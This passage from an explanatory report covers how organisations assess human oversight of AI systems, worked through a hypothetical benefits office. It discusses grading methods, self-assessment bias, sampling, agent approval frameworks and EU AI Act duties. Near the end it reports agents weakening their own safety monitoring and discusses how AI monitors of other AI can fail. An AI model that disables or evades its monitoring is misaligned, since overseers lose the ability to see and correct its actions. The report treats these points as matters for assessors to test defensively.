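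Most claims in the benefits office do not have this problem, because the law sets an income limit. Hardship payments might have it if they depend on judgement. The office could have two specialists decide such claims separately and test caseworkers only on those where the specialists agree. The result would then apply only to the clearer cases, and caseworkers would probably do worse on the rest.

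### Whether people and systems do better together

Single experiments have given conflicting results, so researchers have combined them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed more than 100 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

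Combining people with the AI system brought gains where people alone outperformed the system, and losses where the system outperformed people. This pattern matters more than the average. One plausible explanation is that people who are worse than the system at a task are also poor judges of when the system is wrong.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports a similar result from a newer analysis, in which AI agents search for studies, screen them, extract the data and update the calculation as new work appears, with little human involvement. Among experiments that also measured the AI system alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps widely with the earlier one, so the larger figure is not enough to conclude that people and AI systems now work together less well than before.

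In the benefits office, the system alone makes fewer mistakes than unaided caseworkers. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in this situation, so an assessor should expect something closer to team B than to team A until the office has measured its own results. The averages do not prove that the office should remove its caseworkers, because they measure overall performance and not how much harm each mistake does.

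Much of this evidence predates the use of language models for such work, or comes from systems that give a category or a grade instead of a written argument. The radiologists saw a suggested category, and the recruiters saw grades for each applicant's characteristics. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* comes closer to ordinary office work. It reports two online experiments on how the design of information affects people's ability to catch errors in data an AI system extracted.

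A language model that recommended refusing a claim could also give fluent, confident reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. An office that introduced such a model could test this by planting the same wrong refusals in two forms, with and without the model's written reasons, and comparing how many of the errors caseworkers catch in each form.

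## How oversight is graded

Assessors have to report their findings in a form that other people can use. Suppose an assessor scores the benefits office from 1 to 5 on five components. It gets 5 for the information caseworkers see, 5 for training, 4 for time, 4 for screen design and 1 for authority to override, because a supervisor has to approve every override and approves only one in ten. Six common grading methods would give readers very different impressions of this office.

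| Method | Result for the office | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored checklist | Ticks for information, training, time and screen, and a blank for authority | Which features the office has |
| Percentage of items met | 4 of 5, or 80% | How much of the list the office has completed |
| Maturity levels | 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1, with a mean of 3.8 | How developed each practice is |
| Weakest component | 1 | How bad the worst gap is |
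| Pass or fail, with level 3 required throughout | Fail | Whether the office meets the requirement |
| Auditor's written opinion | Caseworkers can recognise wrong recommendations but can rarely correct them | What the auditor thinks is wrong, and why |

### Checklists and percentages

An unscored list such as the EDPS checklist suits a manager looking for gaps, since every blank box is something to fix or explain. Readers outside the organisation can see which items are missing, but they can't tell from the list whether those items matter more than the ones in place.

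A percentage makes offices easier to compare, but it treats every item as equally important. If the EDPS form were scored this way, an office with 37 of the 39 boxes ticked would get 95%. The two blanks might be staff rotation and a refresher course for top management, or they might be permission to override and the power to stop the system. The percentage also depends on how many items the form has on each subject. It has four on user training and one on stopping the system, so training would count four times as much.

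Saxton's AI Adoption Controls Framework reports the share of controls that have reached their target level. By this measure, a control one level short of its target counts the same as one that does not exist, so the framework also reports the mean level in each domain.

### Maturity levels

Assessors of software development have long used maturity levels. *UPCASE* (2019), a method for small organisations to assess how they make software usable, describes two ways to report them. An assessor can give each area its own level, which produces a profile like the office's 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1. The assessor can instead give the whole organisation one level, which it reaches only when a specified set of areas meets a required standard.

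Saxton scores each control from 0 to 5 and describes five levels. Applied to one practice, the comparison of a claimant's stated income with the records, they might look like this:

| Level | Saxton's description | The income check in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Initial | Individual effort, undocumented | A few conscientious caseworkers do it |
| 2, Developing | Partial or local practice | One team does it |
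| 3, Defined | Documented, owned and applied across the organisation | A written rule covers every team, and a named manager is responsible for it |
| 4, Managed | Measured, assured and reported | The office tests how many mismatches caseworkers miss and reports the result |
| 5, Optimising | Improved continuously against outcomes | The office changes the check when results are poor, then tests again |

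Saxton regards level 3 as the foundation every organisation should have. Reaching it shows that the check is an established practice in every team in the office, but not that it catches errors. Level 4 is better evidence because the office has to measure the check. However, the general description sets no hit rate, so an office could reach level 4 while reporting that its caseworkers miss half of the mismatches.

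Levels are often cumulative. MITRE, an American research non-profit, lets organisations advance in its AI maturity model only after they have achieved the previous level's benchmarks. *Scoring & Implementation*, from Defra, the British environment department, requires an organisation to meet every criterion at a level and at all levels below it. Under such a rule, an office that measured its income check carefully but had never documented it would stay at level 2.

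The same level number can mean different things in different maturity models. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) adapts part of a Microsoft maturity model to the supervision of AI systems. Its level 3 requires teams to map risks and supervision methods correctly and publicly, so a team with excellent oversight that published nothing could not reach it. The paper treats any controls at level 1 as "safety-washing", because false reassurance may do additional harm. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a control framework for companies that use AI agents, criticises existing maturity models for measuring whether governance processes exist. At one of its own higher levels, an organisation measures and reports its capacity for oversight.

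*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) presents its five numbered levels of "human oversight posture" as categories, not measures of maturity. At the lowest level, an organisation accepts AI outputs without systematic review. At level 3, people review outputs at defined points before anyone acts on them. At a higher level, people set aims and limits, and the AI system works within them under limited supervision. If the benefits office removed its caseworkers and kept only general rules, it might move up this scale while more errors reached claimants.

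### A peer-reviewed maturity model

*trustSense* (Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues, 2025) presents a peer-reviewed tool for measuring the maturity of human oversight. All five authors have ties to trustilio, the company that developed it. Teams answer questionnaires about themselves and receive a score out of 5, with advice on how to improve. The questions cover 12 human traits, including resilience, integrity, problem-solving and motivation, plus a block on technical proficiency. Each dimension has equal weight, and none covers authority to override, so the benefits office could score well without anyone noticing its main fault.

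Kioskli and colleagues tested the software by having scripts submit answers for invented teams. Higher answers produced higher scores and more advanced advice, which shows that the calculation works but not that real teams answer accurately. They also ran a pilot at a European healthcare provider that uses an AI diagnostic tool. The team that built and maintained the algorithms scored 3.9, and the cybersecurity team scored 3.5. Three months after management used the results to plan training and mentoring, scores on the weakest dimensions had risen by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

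As Kioskli and colleagues describe it, the pilot did not include the clinicians who used the diagnostic tool, although the assessment has a questionnaire for such users. The later scores were self-assessments too, and there was no comparison group. Staff may have improved, or they may have learned from the advice what a good answer looked like. The pilot shows that managers can act on such scores, but it does not show whether anyone caught more errors.

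### When the weakest component sets the score

Ahmad Noureddine, founder of the company AtivoLabs, proposes a maturity model with five components, five levels and three risk tiers. It uses "floor-based" scoring to prevent good scores from offsetting weaknesses in how an organisation has designed its oversight. The model appears in the third paper of his "Human Layer" series, which he self-published on Zenodo, an open research repository.

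The components come from the series' second paper, *The Human Layer Architecture* (Noureddine, 2026). They are decision gates, escalation protocols, accountability structures, override mechanisms and interfaces that help people judge how far to trust the system. Noureddine argues that they depend on one another, so removing any one breaks the guarantees the others provide.

The benefits office shows why grading by the minimum can be right. Its mean of 3.8 is close to "Managed" on Saxton's scale, while its minimum of 1 is "Initial". Averaging lets a high score for training offset a low score for authority. But Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power is necessary for effective oversight, and a caseworker cannot correct a recommendation when her supervisor refuses consent, however well trained she is.

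A simple measure from Manheim and Homewood, coverage × detection × remediation, puts a number on the loss. Suppose caseworkers review all 1,000 recommendations, recognise 60% of the wrong ones and get consent to correct one in ten of those:

100% × 60% × 10% = 6%

The office corrects three of its 50 daily errors. If perfect training raised detection to 100%, it would correct five. If supervisors approved every justified override and detection stayed at 60%, it would correct 30. The mean of the three rates is 57%, which suggests that the office corrects more than half of its errors. (The measure ignores correct recommendations that caseworkers wrongly override, so an assessor still needs the false-alarm rate.)

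The minimum is a good summary only when a low score means that people lack something they need, not merely that a document is missing. In this example, a 1 means that caseworkers can hardly ever override. On Saxton's scale, it would mean that a practice depends on individuals and nobody has written it down. An office where supervisors had always let experienced caseworkers override, without any rule, might get a 1 for authority on that scale and still correct most of the errors its staff found.

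Another objection is that using the lowest score as the overall grade hides progress. If the office had scored 1 on all five components a year ago, it would since have improved four of them greatly but would still get a 1 overall. Managers who see no reward for a year's work may stop investing, and a reader could not tell from the grade whether the office had improved or done nothing.

The result also depends on how the assessor divides up the components. If the assessor combined authority and screen design into "ability to intervene" and averaged them, that component would score 2.5, and so would the office. Noureddine's list has no separate component for time or training, so an office with overworked caseworkers might get a different minimum under his model. A longer list makes a low minimum more likely by chance. Suppose every component is really at level 3, but assessors have an independent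 10% chance of scoring each one too low. The minimum will be too low 41% of the time with five components and 88% of the time with 20.

*Quantifying Human Oversight* (2026), by Varyon, a company that sells an AI platform, multiplies scores for five factors, including the effectiveness of overrides and the quality of staff engagement. The total is zero if any factor is zero, or if a person needs more time to intervene than remains before an action becomes irreversible. But five factors of 80% each multiply to 33%, and ten to 11%, so an organisation can look worse merely because the assessor measured more things.

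Another vendor, Cohesion, combines a weighted total with a minimum for each of seven dimensions. Override capability carries only 11% of the weight, so an office with full marks for everything else and none for overrides would score 89% overall, but it would still fail for missing the override minimum. This compromise is sensible because the necessary conditions justify a minimum for each component, and once an office has met every minimum, a better screen may well make up for a little less time. For the benefits office, an assessor should publish all five scores, put the 1 for authority first and leave out the mean.

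### Pass marks and written opinions

Pass-or-fail grades are easy to act on because an office that fails can be required to fix the fault before it uses the system again. The *Judgment Assurance Framework (JA)* applies this method to human judgement in important decisions made with AI. Organisations record each judgement when it is made, and a minimum standard determines whether they conform. How informative a pass is depends on what the test requires. The benefits office, for example, would pass a test that only required a person to sign each decision.

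A written opinion can explain a result in more detail than a pass or fail. Cyber security, where governments have used maturity levels for years, offers an example. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports an audit of the department that runs the Australian parliament's computer network. The department had implemented seven of eight mandatory security strategies below the required level, which is a clear fail, but the auditors concluded that its basic controls were "partly effective", meaning they gave some protection.

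British reviewers write longer opinions. The UK Government's *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026), a sample report about an invented ministry, checks the ministry's self-assessment against a profile set by the government. It then identifies good practice and areas for improvement, and makes specific recommendations. Such a report could recommend that the benefits office change its consent rule before spending more on training. But readers cannot easily rank 50 offices from written opinions, and two auditors may mean different things by "partly effective".

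### Averaging levels

Maturity levels are ordinal, meaning they rank practices without measuring how far apart they are. The step from level 3 to level 4 may not be the same size as the step from level 2 to level 3, but averaging the levels treats all steps as equal.

Unequal steps between levels can change which office has the higher mean score. Suppose one office scores 3 and 3 on two components, and another scores 1 and 4. Their means are 3 and 2.5. If moving from level 3 to level 4 is worth three ordinary steps, level 4 should count as 6, and the means become 3 and 3.5, which puts the second office ahead. Using the minimum score avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the levels, but it still assumes that a 3 for training and a 3 for authority are comparable.

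### Agreement between assessors

A score means little if another assessor would give a different one. A manager might give the benefits office a 4 for authority because its policy allows overrides, while a caseworker would give it a 1 because her supervisor refuses them.

Simple agreement rates can flatter assessors. Suppose two assessors judge whether an organisation meets each of 50 controls. Each finds that it meets 40, and they agree on 40 of the 50 judgements, or 80%. Two people who each said "met" 80% of the time at random would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

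kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

*A Digital Game Maturity Model (DGMM)* (2017), which compared ratings by several people in the same organisation, classes agreement below 0.44 as poor and above 0.78 as excellent. For ordered levels, it treats Kendall's W as the better statistic, which measures whether raters put items in the same order. W can mislead when a pass mark matters. If one assessor scored every component exactly one level below the other, W could show perfect agreement even though one assessor passed the office and the other failed it.

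Some tools hide disagreement within a team. For larger teams, trustSense keeps a running total and a count of responses, and discards individual scores to protect anonymity. A team average of 3 could mean that everyone answered 3, or that half answered 1 and half answered 5. An office could record the spread of scores and still keep staff anonymous by storing how many people gave each score.

### Self-grading

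The best evidence on self-grading comes from public health. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared countries' mandatory self-assessments with voluntary evaluations that included outside experts. It matched 1,445 pairs of scores from 93 countries between 2016 and 2023, counting each of the five levels as 20 points on a 100-point scale. Self-assessed scores were 13.2 points higher on average (95% interval 10.3 to 16.0), or about two thirds of a level.

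The gap fell from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 6 in 2022–2023, as the World Health Organization revised both tools. In the latest editions, 25 of 28 matched indicators showed no significant average difference. Clearer definitions may explain much of the narrowing, but different countries took part in each period. The last period also had only 22 evaluations, so some real differences may have gone undetected. The outside scores are an imperfect measure too. Bishowkarma and colleagues note that earlier studies found no clear link between either set of scores and how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic.

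Cyber security audits have also found that organisations overrate themselves. In New South Wales, all nine agencies in one audit had overstated their maturity on at least one of 20 mandatory requirements, according to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*. Seven could not provide evidence for their ratings on a set of eight basic security controls. FST Media reports that two agencies had claimed to have an approved security plan when they had none. Australia's national audit office (ANAO) found that two of three federal bodies had misjudged a security measure they reported as fully implemented.

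An earlier ANAO audit, *Cyber Resilience*, warned that flaws in a maturity model could lead organisations to overstate their compliance by accident. Governments have started to check self-assessments. Australia planned a pilot to verify self-assessments for 2024–25, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*. Britain introduced independent reviews in 2023, and Vincent Devine, a senior official, later told MPs that the government had probably been unrealistic to rely on self-assessment, Computer Weekly reported.

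None of these studies concerned human oversight of AI, but they still give good reason to check self-assessed levels. This matters especially near a pass mark, where a difference of two thirds of a level can decide the result.

### Working to the metric

Once a score affects budgets or careers, people have a reason to raise it in the easiest way. If the benefits office's managers had to reach a mean of 4, they could raise the scores for time and screen design to 5 and report a mean of 4.2, with authority still at 1. If they had to raise the lowest score, they could rewrite the policy to permit overrides while supervisors kept questioning everyone who made one.

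Targets for caseworkers can do more damage. If the office demanded a 5% override rate because the system is wrong 5% of the time, caseworkers could meet the target by overriding 50 correct recommendations a day. The office would then make 100 wrong decisions a day, 50 from the system's errors and 50 from the overrides. An office graded on how few errors it finds would get its best grade by not looking for them. Manheim and Homewood add that firms have incentives to hide failures, or at least not to look very hard for them.

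### Who sets the required level

The EDPS wants more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where a system poses a high risk to people's rights, and accepts lighter arrangements where the risk is lower. Kandikatla and Radeljić apply the same principle to choosing a human role. Risk tiers like Noureddine's are meant to let the required level in a graded model rise with the risk. The benefits office might require level 2 for a system that sorts incoming post, level 3 for one that recommends awards and level 4 for one that recommends refusals.

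The choice of those numbers can matter more than the scoring rule. Saxton lets each organisation choose its own target for each control, with level 3 as the default. An organisation that aims lower has to write down why, who approved the decision and when it will review it. This gives an assessor a record to check, but the approver may be the manager who would have to pay for the improvement.

Governments can set the level themselves. Since July 2022, Australia has required federal bodies to implement all eight of its basic security strategies to Maturity Level 2, according to the country's signals intelligence agency (ASD, 2023). New South Wales, by contrast, let its agencies choose not to implement a requirement. Even in self-assessments, only five of 104 agencies reported level 3 or above on every requirement.

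Vendors also set thresholds. Cohesion marks an "Article 14 threshold" on each of its dimensions, but Article 14 of the AI Act contains no scores, so these thresholds are the vendor's interpretation of the law.

When the required level of oversight depends on a risk tier, managers can also pass by classifying a system as less risky instead of improving its oversight. The person who assigns the tier should therefore not be the person who has to meet the required level. It also helps to base the requirement on how much harm is acceptable. If the benefits office's board decided to accept at most 25 wrong decisions a day, caseworkers would have to correct at least half of the system's 50 daily errors, and more if they introduced new ones. An assessor could test that requirement directly, whatever maturity level the office had given itself.

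## Assessing oversight when people cannot review every output

Suppose the benefits office lets its system decide all 1,000 claims a day, and no caseworker reads a claim before the decision takes effect. The system still gets 50 wrong, and the board still accepts at most 25.

An organisation may give up case-by-case review because the system acts faster than anyone can react, or because it produces more than the staff can read. Hiring more reviewers would not solve the speed problem. *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of payment networks, which judge whether a transaction is legitimate in the fraction of a second between a tap and the approval beep.

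An organisation can review more outputs by paying for more reviewers. At eight minutes a claim, the office needs 20 caseworkers to review 1,000 claims a day, and would need 400 to review 20,000. An assessor should find out whether reviewing every output is impossible or only expensive, because managers may describe an expensive review as impossible.

### Time to harm and time to act

A person can prevent a harm only if:

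time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The time staff have to correct an error starts when the error occurs. For example, a system wrongly stops a claimant's benefit at 10:00, and the office sends its payment file to the bank at 16:00 every day. Staff check alerts once an hour, take eight minutes to review a claim and wait 20 minutes for a supervisor's consent to reverse the decision. In the worst case they need 88 minutes, and they have six hours. If the same error happens at 17:00 on a Friday and staff do not return until 09:00 on Monday, they are back 41 hours after Saturday's file went to the bank without the claimant's payment.

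A burst of errors can also use up the time available to respond. If a fault sets off 50 alerts at once and one person handles them, the last claim waits more than six hours. Assessors should therefore time the response in a drill that includes a weekend and a burst of alerts, because an average from quiet weekdays would not reflect either problem.

People may notice a problem at once and still react too slowly. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose stabiliser software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little training and information about the software, and they hesitated or struggled to override it. These failures contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

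An organisation can also lengthen the time before a mistake causes harm. If the office kept paying claimants for three days after every decision to stop a benefit, staff would have time to correct mistakes without working any faster, though the office would pay some people who were no longer entitled. Where no person could react fast enough, the organisation needs safeguards that work without human intervention. The draft European standard from DIN also covers this case.

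### What can replace case-by-case review

| Substitute | What it can catch | What it cannot catch | How an assessor can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Known warning signs, such as conflicting income records | Errors that look like ordinary decisions | Trigger an alert unannounced and time the response |
| Approval of selected actions | Errors in the listed actions, before they take effect | Errors in all other actions | Search the logs for serious actions that nobody approved |
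| Preset limits | Any action outside the limit, at any speed | Wrong actions within the limit | Attempt a forbidden action |
| Sampling of logs | Ordinary-looking errors, including kinds nobody expected | Most individual errors, and any harm before the review | Have someone else recheck the sampled cases |
| Shutdown | Nothing by itself, but it prevents further harm once someone notices a fault | Harm already done | Stop the system in a drill and run the fallback |

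Preset limits suit fast systems best because nobody has to react. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, includes a case study of a payroll agent at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action beyond the agent's authority. The ceiling would stop the agent from paying out ten times the payroll, but by itself it would not catch two employees receiving each other's salaries, because the total would be the same.

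IMDA prefers software-enforced limits over written instructions telling an agent what to avoid, because the agent may not follow the instructions. An assessor can test these limits by logging in with restricted permissions and trying to get around them. At the property company City Developments Limited, testers used seven accounts to ask an internal agent indirect questions about business areas those accounts could not access.

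Requiring human approval works even for a fast system if the action can wait. But the organisation has to choose which actions need approval, and harm can build up from the actions it leaves out. If an office required approval only for payments above 1,000 euros, two wrong payments of 600 euros to the same claimant would both go through.

One approval can also cover many later actions. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for the session, and permission to run a command can be permanent within a project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a command looks suspicious. This spares users constant requests, but an assessor should count how many actions each approval covered.

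The organisation must also decide what happens when no approver is available. IMDA suggests that systems deny the action by default. That is sensible when an agent is about to delete records, but when it is about to renew a family's benefit, denying the action causes the harm that oversight should prevent.

Shutdown has a similar weakness. If the office has moved its 20 caseworkers to other jobs, stopping the system would leave 1,000 claims a day undecided. IMDA also warns that staff may forget how to do critical work manually once agents have taken it over. A shutdown drill should therefore continue until people have decided some claims without the system.

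### What a 10% sample finds

Suppose the system wrongly treats a one-off tax refund as regular income in five of the office's 1,000 daily decisions. Reviewers check a random 10% of each day's decisions. The chance that the sample misses all five faulty decisions is about 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that it contains at least one is about 41%. Over five days, with 25 faulty decisions, the chance rises to 93%.

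Reviewers have to see a faulty decision and also recognise the fault. If they review a random 10% of decisions and recognise 60% of the faults they see, their chance of catching any particular faulty decision is 10% × 60% = 6%. If five decisions a day are faulty, their chance of catching at least one that day is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%.

| | In one day | Over five days |
|---|---|---|
| The sample contains at least one faulty decision | 41% | 93% |
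| Reviewers recognise at least one | 27% | 79% |
| Reviewers recognise at least two | 3% | 45% |

The last row matters because reviewers need to recognise two cases before they suspect a pattern. A single case may look like an isolated mistake, especially when the system makes 45 other errors a day. After a full week, reviewers would probably still not have recognised two.

Sampling finds faults only after the decisions have been made. On average, reviewers would first catch this fault after almost four working days, by which time the system would have made about 19 faulty decisions. The office then has to search its past decisions for the same fault and repay the affected claimants. An assessor can ask what the office did the last time a sample revealed a fault, because correcting only the sampled case would leave the other claimants without their money.

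Reviewers can improve their chances of catching a faulty decision by concentrating on risky claims. Suppose they take half of their 100 cases from a group of 100 claimants with irregular income and half from the other 900. If all five faulty decisions are in the risky group, the daily chance of catching at least one rises from 27% to more than 80%. If all five are among the other 900, it falls to about 16%. An office that samples only the risky group would never discover a fault outside it.

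### Why agents are harder to check

An AI agent may search records, update a database and send letters during one task. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time at tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Suppose an agent completes one of these 27-hour tasks in 300 steps, and a person needs three minutes to check each step. Checking every step would take 15 hours, more than half the labour the agent was supposed to save. Checking only ten important steps, at six minutes each, would take one hour.

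Checking only the finished work takes even less effort, but it can miss harm done along the way. It also comes too late to stop an early mistake from spoiling later steps, as when an agent makes up an inventory figure and then orders goods based on it.

Google and Singapore government agencies tested agents that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. The testers logged the agent's reasoning at each step and found that it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed that it had to include everything it had received. A reviewer who checked only whether the application was complete could have missed the problem. Such logs help diagnose problems, but IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

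Logs and alerts are useful only if they stay intact. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An assessor must therefore ask who can change the monitoring and whether the agents can. The assessor can then test this by trying to switch off an alert or delete a log entry using an agent's permissions.

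### What agent frameworks ask of organisations

IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before use, then require human approval at significant points. These include high-stakes and irreversible actions, and unusual behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and for high-risk actions the approver may have to give written reasons.

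Organisations should also audit the approvals. IMDA suggests tracking override rates and response times, and looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. A low override rate is ambiguous, as it was for VioGén. Response times can reveal more, because someone who approves a complicated request in two seconds cannot have evaluated it.

The Singapore company Dayos shows how an organisation can divide the work. It scored each type of internal IT request on how much damage a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. It then set three levels of autonomy:

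- For 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer. A reviewer audits a selection of these actions biweekly.
- For 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it.
- For 10%, such as security changes, the agent does nothing.

Dayos reasons that errors in the first group cause no lasting damage because every action is reversible. That is doubtful for access requests, which are in this group. The company can withdraw access that the agent wrongly granted, but someone may already have read the files before the audit. The case study also gives no error rates, so it does not show how well the division works.

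The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a written authorisation for each use of an agent, called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). An organisation that uses the same agent for two kinds of work may need two profiles. Each has seven sections:

- A: the agent's identity, purpose and limits
- B: the work, users, systems and data involved
- C: what the agent may do, and which events need a checkpoint
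- D: how the software enforces those limits
- E: the test results required before release or any increase in authority
- F: monitoring, incidents and changes
- G: approvals, review dates and events that require a new authorisation

Section C sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also includes a register of events with serious consequences, which records why each matters, whether the organisation can reverse it and who must approve it. For an agent in the benefits office, part of the section might look like this:

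| Action | Status | Consequence | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award up to 1,000 euros | Permitted | A limited loss, which the office may recover | Sampling afterwards |
| Refuse a claim | Conditional | A family may go without income until the office corrects the error | A caseworker approves |
| Change bank details | Prohibited | Money may go to a fraudster | The software denies access |

The World Economic Forum says that, before releasing an agent, an organisation must test that it can pause the agent, withdraw its access and reverse its work. The Forum also wants time limits for escalation that match the agent's speed, rotation of approvers, and regular exercises using cases with known answers. These exercises resemble planted errors and could let the organisation measure the share of errors its approvers catch.

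The ACAP is more useful to an assessor than a general policy because it specifies what one agent may do and names the people responsible. It is less useful for assessing whether those people judge well. Wang, who helped develop it, writes that such frameworks were not designed to determine whether someone should trust a system for a particular decision. The World Economic Forum drew on workshops and interviews, and calls the model an early contribution. It reports no trial comparing organisations with and without a profile.

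### Whether AI monitoring counts as human oversight

Both frameworks leave part of the checking to machines. IMDA suggests having agents monitor other agents, with some human review. The World Economic Forum allows coded rules to replace a person at some checkpoints, but says no critical boundary should depend on AI oversight alone.

Gaube and colleagues allow technology to support oversight, but both their definition and the EDPS's require a person to take part. The dispute is therefore about how much a machine may do before the person has a role in name only.

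AI monitoring is meant to direct limited human attention to the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose a second AI system reads all 1,000 of the benefits office's daily decisions before they take effect and holds back 100 for human review, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. Reviewers who recognise 60% of errors would correct 24 of them. If they changed no correct decisions, 26 wrong ones would remain, one more than the board's limit of 25. Reviewing a random 10% sample would take the same amount of work but find only three errors a day on average.

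Reviewers see only what the monitor selects. Ten wrong decisions pass without anyone looking at them, and reviewers may come to assume that everything the monitor passes is correct. The EDPS's argument about quasi-automation applies here too. If reviewers accept the monitor's output because a machine produced it, their approval adds little. The monitor may also have the same weaknesses as the system. The World Economic Forum warns that one flaw in a model can affect every agent built on it, so a monitor that uses the same model may miss the errors it was meant to find.

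The objection is strongest against monitors that nobody checks. People are still overseeing the system if they decide what the monitor looks for, examine the evidence behind its warnings, and have the power to act. They should also sample the decisions the monitor passes. In the office, a random daily sample of 100 of the 900 passed decisions would contain about one error, enough to show over several weeks whether the monitor was getting worse.

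If a monitor blocks actions automatically and nobody examines its work, an assessor should record it as a technical control, not human oversight, even though it may prevent more harm than a tired reviewer would. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several agents interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment. People can still oversee these systems by studying results over many cases and changing the guardrails. An assessor should then report that the organisation has systemic oversight but no real-time human oversight, rather than give one grade for both.

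## How the frameworks compare with legal duties

An office that lets a system decide without real-time human oversight may get a fair grade for its systemic oversight and still break the law. Two EU laws set separate rules on human involvement, and an organisation can comply with either one and breach the other. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system, whether it advises staff or decides alone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions made without real human involvement.

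### What the AI Act requires of providers

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk because of its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes some systems that control access to essential public services, and the Act's Annex III names those that evaluate eligibility for public benefits. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines confirm that human involvement does not affect the classification, so the benefits office could not avoid it by pointing to its caseworkers.

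Providers have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, gives oversight the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

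- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

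All five points describe capacities, and none sets a minimum hit rate. A provider might argue that an on-screen warning meets point (b), even if caseworkers still accept all 50 wrong recommendations. But paragraph 4 is meant to implement the earlier paragraphs, which require effective oversight aimed at reducing risk. A regulator could therefore use test results as evidence that a warning did not enable effective oversight. The article does not specify how poor those results would have to be.

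Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Having a second person only countersign the first person's decision would not satisfy this rule. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not cover some of the most serious uses.

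### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define support, but time and access to the income records are plausible examples. The deployer can organise its own staff and resources as it chooses when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so the law does not set a number of claims per caseworker.

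Several other duties affect what an assessor should look for. The deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system on that basis
- suspend the system, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk as the Act defines it
- report a serious incident immediately
- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
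- tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists in decisions about them.

Public authorities must also check that the system is in the EU database and may not use it if it is missing. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.

### Dates and guidance

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, but left their wording unchanged.

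| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Most stand-alone systems, such as those for benefits or recruitment (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as surgical robots (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

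If the benefits office has been using its system since 2025 and never changes it significantly, it has until August 2030 to comply with Article 26. An assessor who visited in December 2026 could report that the office was unprepared, but not that it was in breach.

A related duty in Article 4 of the AI Act already applies. It covers AI literacy, meaning the skills staff need to use AI sensibly. The 2026 Regulation weakened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures that support its development. The change does not relax Article 26, which will require overseers to have the necessary training.

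The 2026 Regulation also extends the Commission's task of writing guidelines to all of Article 26. The Commission planned guidance on high-risk requirements and deployers' duties for 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In May, its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still described that guidance as future work. Until the Commission issues it, organisations can consult national material such as AESIA's *Human oversight guideline*.

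### When a decision counts as automated

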